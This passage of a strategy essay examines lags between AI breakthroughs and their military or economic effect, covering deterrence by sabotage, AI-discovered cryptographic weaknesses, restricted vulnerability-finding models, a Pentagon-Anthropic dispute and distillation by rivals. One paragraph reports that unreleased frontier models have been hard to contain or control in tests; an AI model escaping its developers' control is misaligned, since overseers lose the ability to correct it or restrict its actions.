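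*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that deterrence works between nuclear states because each can retaliate, but fails in a race to AGI because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. This assumes there is no lag between completing an AGI and gaining that dominance. When one country completed its AGI, the other would still have all its submarines and missiles, and it would keep its ability to retaliate until the winner had built something that could remove it.

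### Whether threats of sabotage would work

Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the launch of a weapon is an unmistakable trigger. In 1949, American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute doubts that any similar sign will reveal the arrival of superintelligence. A rival might therefore miss the crucial advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a rival might also mistake ordinary research for that advance and attack without cause.

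Sabotage might also do too little damage. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, argues that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it. When the Stuxnet computer worm attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy games the essay describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

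Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has tested the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one trigger, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for others to react. They also consider AI projects easy to disrupt, because data centers are large and hard to hide, security at most laboratories is weak, and a few suppliers make the best chips.

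MIRI's objection about delay is strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence altogether, but weaker if the aim is to keep one country from dominating. A six-month delay is enough to cancel a six-month lead, provided the leader does not delay its rival just as much in return.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance of each step, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his second step already requires the attacks to cause a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of that delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance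 that the United States also backs down. These are personal judgments, but they imply that a leader is far from certain to use its lead without interruption.

The debate focuses on the period before superintelligence exists, when triggers are hardest to define. Rivals would probably get a clearer signal later, if the leader began deploying large numbers of interceptors in orbit or sensors at sea. By then it might be too late to stop the AI, as Pimpale warns, but rivals might still have time to disrupt the construction or build more weapons.

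Other strategists would rather reduce the incentive to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. A rival confident in its second strike could probably tolerate well-protected American data centers, but one that had begun to doubt its second strike might attack before the protection was finished.

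## AI in cryptography, cybersecurity and the military: the lags seen in 2026

The arguments about nuclear rivals concern AI that nobody has built yet, but in 2026 AI produced several capabilities that armies and intelligence agencies clearly wanted. As of early December, none was publicly known to have changed the outcome of a war, a crisis or an economic contest, so the delays so far give only a minimum for the lag.

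### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), this happened "in recent months" during tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

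Without those dates, outsiders cannot measure the lag. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the companies and the Trump administration had been going on since the summer. The public warning came on December 2, between ten weeks and six months after the talks began. The talks concerned unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics in general, so they may have begun before the discoveries.

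It is also unclear whether there is a working capability yet. By VandeHei's account, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main systems in use on the internet, shows why finding a weakness is different from reading messages. A computer multiplies a known point *P* on a curve by a secret number *k* and publishes the result:

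$$Q=kP$$

An eavesdropper knows *P* and *Q* and has to work out *k*. For a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method took only 2<sup>100</sup> steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2<sup>80</sup> steps, it would need two weeks.

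The companies have not disclosed where their findings fall on this scale, or whether they concern elliptic curves. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian collected the public clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that a widely used 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. The programmer Filippo Valsorda reached a similar conclusion from the list of algorithms that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, had flagged in its guidance. If Valsorda is right, foreign codebreakers could have used the same list to work out where to look.

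In a joint statement on December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected it to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach.

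Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses itself. The public also doesn't know whether any intelligence agency has used them to read messages.

### Why warn everyone?

Britain hid its success against Enigma throughout the war and made commanders find a cover source before they acted on decrypted messages. In 2026 the US government told everyone to change their cryptography. It had a stronger reason to do so than Britain, because the weak algorithms protect American networks as well as foreign ones, while Britain did not depend on Enigma for its own messages.

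Two companies had separately found weaknesses within months of each other. This was another reason to act now, because the earlier conceal-or-reveal calculation favors acting when the enemy is likely to find out anyway. But the two discoveries are only weak evidence about what a Chinese laboratory could do. Both companies are American, use similar methods and have plenty of computing power, and they did not say in their statement whether they had found the same weaknesses.

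Codebreaking can also yield useful intelligence from older messages than it did in the 1940s. Hinsley thought most Enigma messages were useless after a week. Today an agency can record encrypted traffic and wait until it can break the encryption. In an announcement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. Switching to new cryptography protects future messages but not recordings of old ones, so an attacker that has been recording can still use a break after the target upgrades. A break achieved in 2029 could still expose a diplomatic message from 2026, if its contents still mattered.

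### Changing the locks

Replacing the cryptography will take much longer than announcing the problem. The main deadlines are:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | first half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |
| Most important US government systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
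| Remaining US government systems | 2035 |

The last two rows follow *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead describes President Trump's June 2026 executive order as moving the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Both accounts may soon be out of date because, according to Soghoian, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, is preparing a faster timetable.

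The replacement algorithms already exist, so the remaining delay is in deploying them. Operators have to find every use of the old methods, and some equipment cannot be updated. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests stronger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for such equipment. Deployment is fastest where a few companies control the software. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything.

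Secrecy makes the work harder because an operator who does not know which algorithm is weak cannot tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details have promised not to reveal them, so they cannot advise anyone. Bletchley had a similar problem in 1941, when the officials who allocated clerks could not know what the clerks were for. Soghoian also warns that a rushed change could cause new failures.

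AI may also find weaknesses in the replacements. On November 30, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical attack but became "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards. If AI keeps improving at mathematics, defenders may still have to change their cryptography more than once. Organizations that make their algorithms easy to swap will have a much shorter lag the second time.

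### A disputed pause

The government may also have slowed the research itself. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). VandeHei separately reported such a request but could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

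One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If these figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead in this field. The real loss may be smaller, because the 90-day estimate is for models in general, not codebreaking. A follower that relies on copying may also need longer than its calendar lag to catch a leader that has stopped, as happened in Gan's model.

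Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research themselves, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The US government failed to control the spread of encryption programs in the 1990s. But anyone could copy those programs, whereas a new attack might require a very strong AI model and many chips, which a government can restrict more easily. The attack itself would be much easier to steal than to rediscover. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear that China will steal the work. A pause would limit what there is to steal, but it would also delay the defenders' search for other weaknesses.

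OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work. OpenAI and Anthropic had been less accommodating in a joint statement the day before, which described attacking one's own cryptography as best practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Both companies have a commercial interest in being allowed to continue, but the history of radar partly supports their position. Britain got centimeter-wave radar sooner by sharing the magnetron with foreign engineers, and clearance rules could exclude many of the foreign experts who work for American AI companies.

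### Software flaws: quick to find, slow to repair

Attackers do not need new mathematics if they can find a mistake in a particular program, and AI has become very good at finding such mistakes. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its model for this kind of work. When it announced version 5.2 in November 2026, it said that Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

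The NSA was using Mythos by August. According to the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. Other officials said that tests were under way to see whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. On this evidence, the NSA had begun using Mythos for defense, but the public record shows only tests of its use for attack.

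A company can run more copies of a model to find more flaws, but repairs take people and time. Someone has to write the repair, check that it does not break anything else, and install it on machines that may be running a hospital or an airfield. Suppose an organization learns of 80 flaws a month and can repair 100. If, with AI, it learns of 400 a month and can repair 200, it falls behind by 200 flaws every month. It would then have to decide which flaws matter most.

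Hurried repairs can also do damage. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* described a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This one confirmed case shows that patching can cause outages, but not how often it does.

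Restricting Mythos gives selected defenders a head start, and Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of how much that helps. If attackers take six months on average to get an equally good model, and a defender takes three months on average to find and repair its flaws, the defender has a 67% chance of finishing first. If finding and repairing them takes a year on average, the chance is 33%. Many organizations with old equipment and few engineers probably need closer to a year.

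When the NSA finds a software flaw, it also has to choose between attack and defense. If it has the software maker fix the flaw, the NSA can no longer exploit it against foreign users who install the fix. If it keeps the flaw secret, American users stay exposed, and this is riskier than it used to be because a rival's AI could find the same flaw at any time. The US government has a formal procedure for making such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks is unbalanced.

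### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In mid-July 2026, the Air Force ordered many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems. Contractors that missed the September 1 deadline, about six weeks away, risked losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned they could ignore the order for now.

The order stemmed from a public feud between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over limits Anthropic wanted to place on the military's use of its models. The NSA could keep using Anthropic's products despite the ban. One recently departed official told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

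The delay came from getting permission, and a private company had a say in it. When the military and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed over custody of the atomic bomb in 1948, Truman could settle the dispute in two days because both worked for him and the government owned the bombs. He could not have made a company accept terms it disliked as easily. The Pentagon can threaten a company's sales, but it found in 2026 that it may then lose a tool its own agencies consider essential.

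It is uncertain how much delay the dispute caused. Some contractors may have spent weeks removing software they were later allowed to keep, and they now have reason to hesitate before building Anthropic's models into anything new. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. An official disputing the charge that the department was slow told the Times that it had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of the model's commercial release.

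Four days is very fast for the Pentagon, but it is the time taken to get access to a model, not to change how the forces fight. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient, because the armed forces also have to integrate, test and deploy them, a process that took the US Navy about fifteen years with radio.

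### Stronger models that stay inside

Anthropic and OpenAI also hold back some of their own capabilities. On November 24, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees doubt the companies can ever safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control even in tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Employees were debating whether to keep such models internal, sell narrower products or stop training stronger ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

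This kind of delay has no close parallel in the wartime cases. Britain held back Window because the Germans might copy it, not because anyone feared the foil strips would behave unpredictably. A model may excel at mathematics and still not be ready to run a weapon or a network if its developer cannot reliably control it. For those uses, the lag may not have started, because it begins with a working demonstration, which has to include control.

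A model can have effects even if its developer keeps it internal. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses, and a company can also use such models to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo imagined leading companies "going quiet" in this way to protect their lead. This makes a lead harder to measure, because outsiders can compare only public models. The leader may be further ahead than they think, but a Chinese company may also be holding back a model.

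The government is also involved earlier than most people knew. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In early August the administration told the leading companies that it would review new models for dangers such as the ability to make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive whom the Times did not name objected that open models can be just as dangerous.

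### How quickly rivals copy

While American companies and agencies settle these questions, their rivals can learn from the models that are already public. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", which requires access to the teacher's output but not its code. Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford project that cost about $600. The team started with a small model that Meta had already trained and taught it to imitate one of OpenAI's, so the $600 did not cover building a model from scratch. Distillation is therefore cheapest for a rival that already has a good model of its own.

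Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it may miss differences on the hardest problems, and a percentage gap cannot be converted directly into a lag in months. American experts cited by the Times put China six months or less behind in models but probably years behind in making advanced chips.

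These two gaps affect different capabilities. A Chinese company with an equally good model could immediately search for software flaws. If a cryptographic attack needs enormous computing power, a shortage of chips could delay it for much longer, unless spies stole a method that needed far less.

Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers in AI companies and get exclusive access to important new models before their public release. This would lengthen the Pentagon's lead, because outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. For example, if a rival needs four months to distill a released model, delaying the release by three months gives the Pentagon a seven-month lead. But if the Pentagon takes a year to integrate the model, the rival will have its copy five months before American forces can use the original. The rival would also have to integrate its copy, but if it did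 so in less than five months, it could gain the advantage despite having the weaker model.

### Where AI was faster

The clearest improvement over the historical cases is in production and distribution:

| Step | Earlier case | 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the capability to users | 55 months for British radar | 4 days for Gemini at the Pentagon |
| Deciding on use | 14 months for Window, from the planned date | under a month to suspend the order against Anthropic |
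| Telling the public | about 30 years for Ultra | at most about 6 months for the cryptographic weaknesses |
| Countering the capability | 5 months for Germany against Window | up to 7 months for Anthropic and OpenAI, about 4 to 9 years for many government systems |

The first row makes AI look too fast by comparison, because Britain's 55 months included building the organization that used the radar, while the Pentagon's four days included no such work. Bletchley is a fairer comparison. Once it had the bombes, it could start reading a new Enigma key within days, but it took most of a year to get useful intelligence to commanders.

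Decisions were also faster, but less final. The Air Force suspended its order without resolving the dispute behind it, so the Pentagon could reverse itself again. Britain took far longer to decide to use Window, but bomber crews used it within ten days of Churchill's approval.

Countering was the only step where some of the 2026 delays were much longer than the wartime ones. Germany had to modify only its own radar sets, whereas governments have to find and replace cryptography in a huge number of machines, many of which they don't own. A rival that developed a working attack in 2028 would probably find Anthropic and OpenAI protected, but could still use the attack against many government networks. Because governments are slow to replace their cryptography, the rival could have several years to use the attack, even if its technical lead lasted only a few months.
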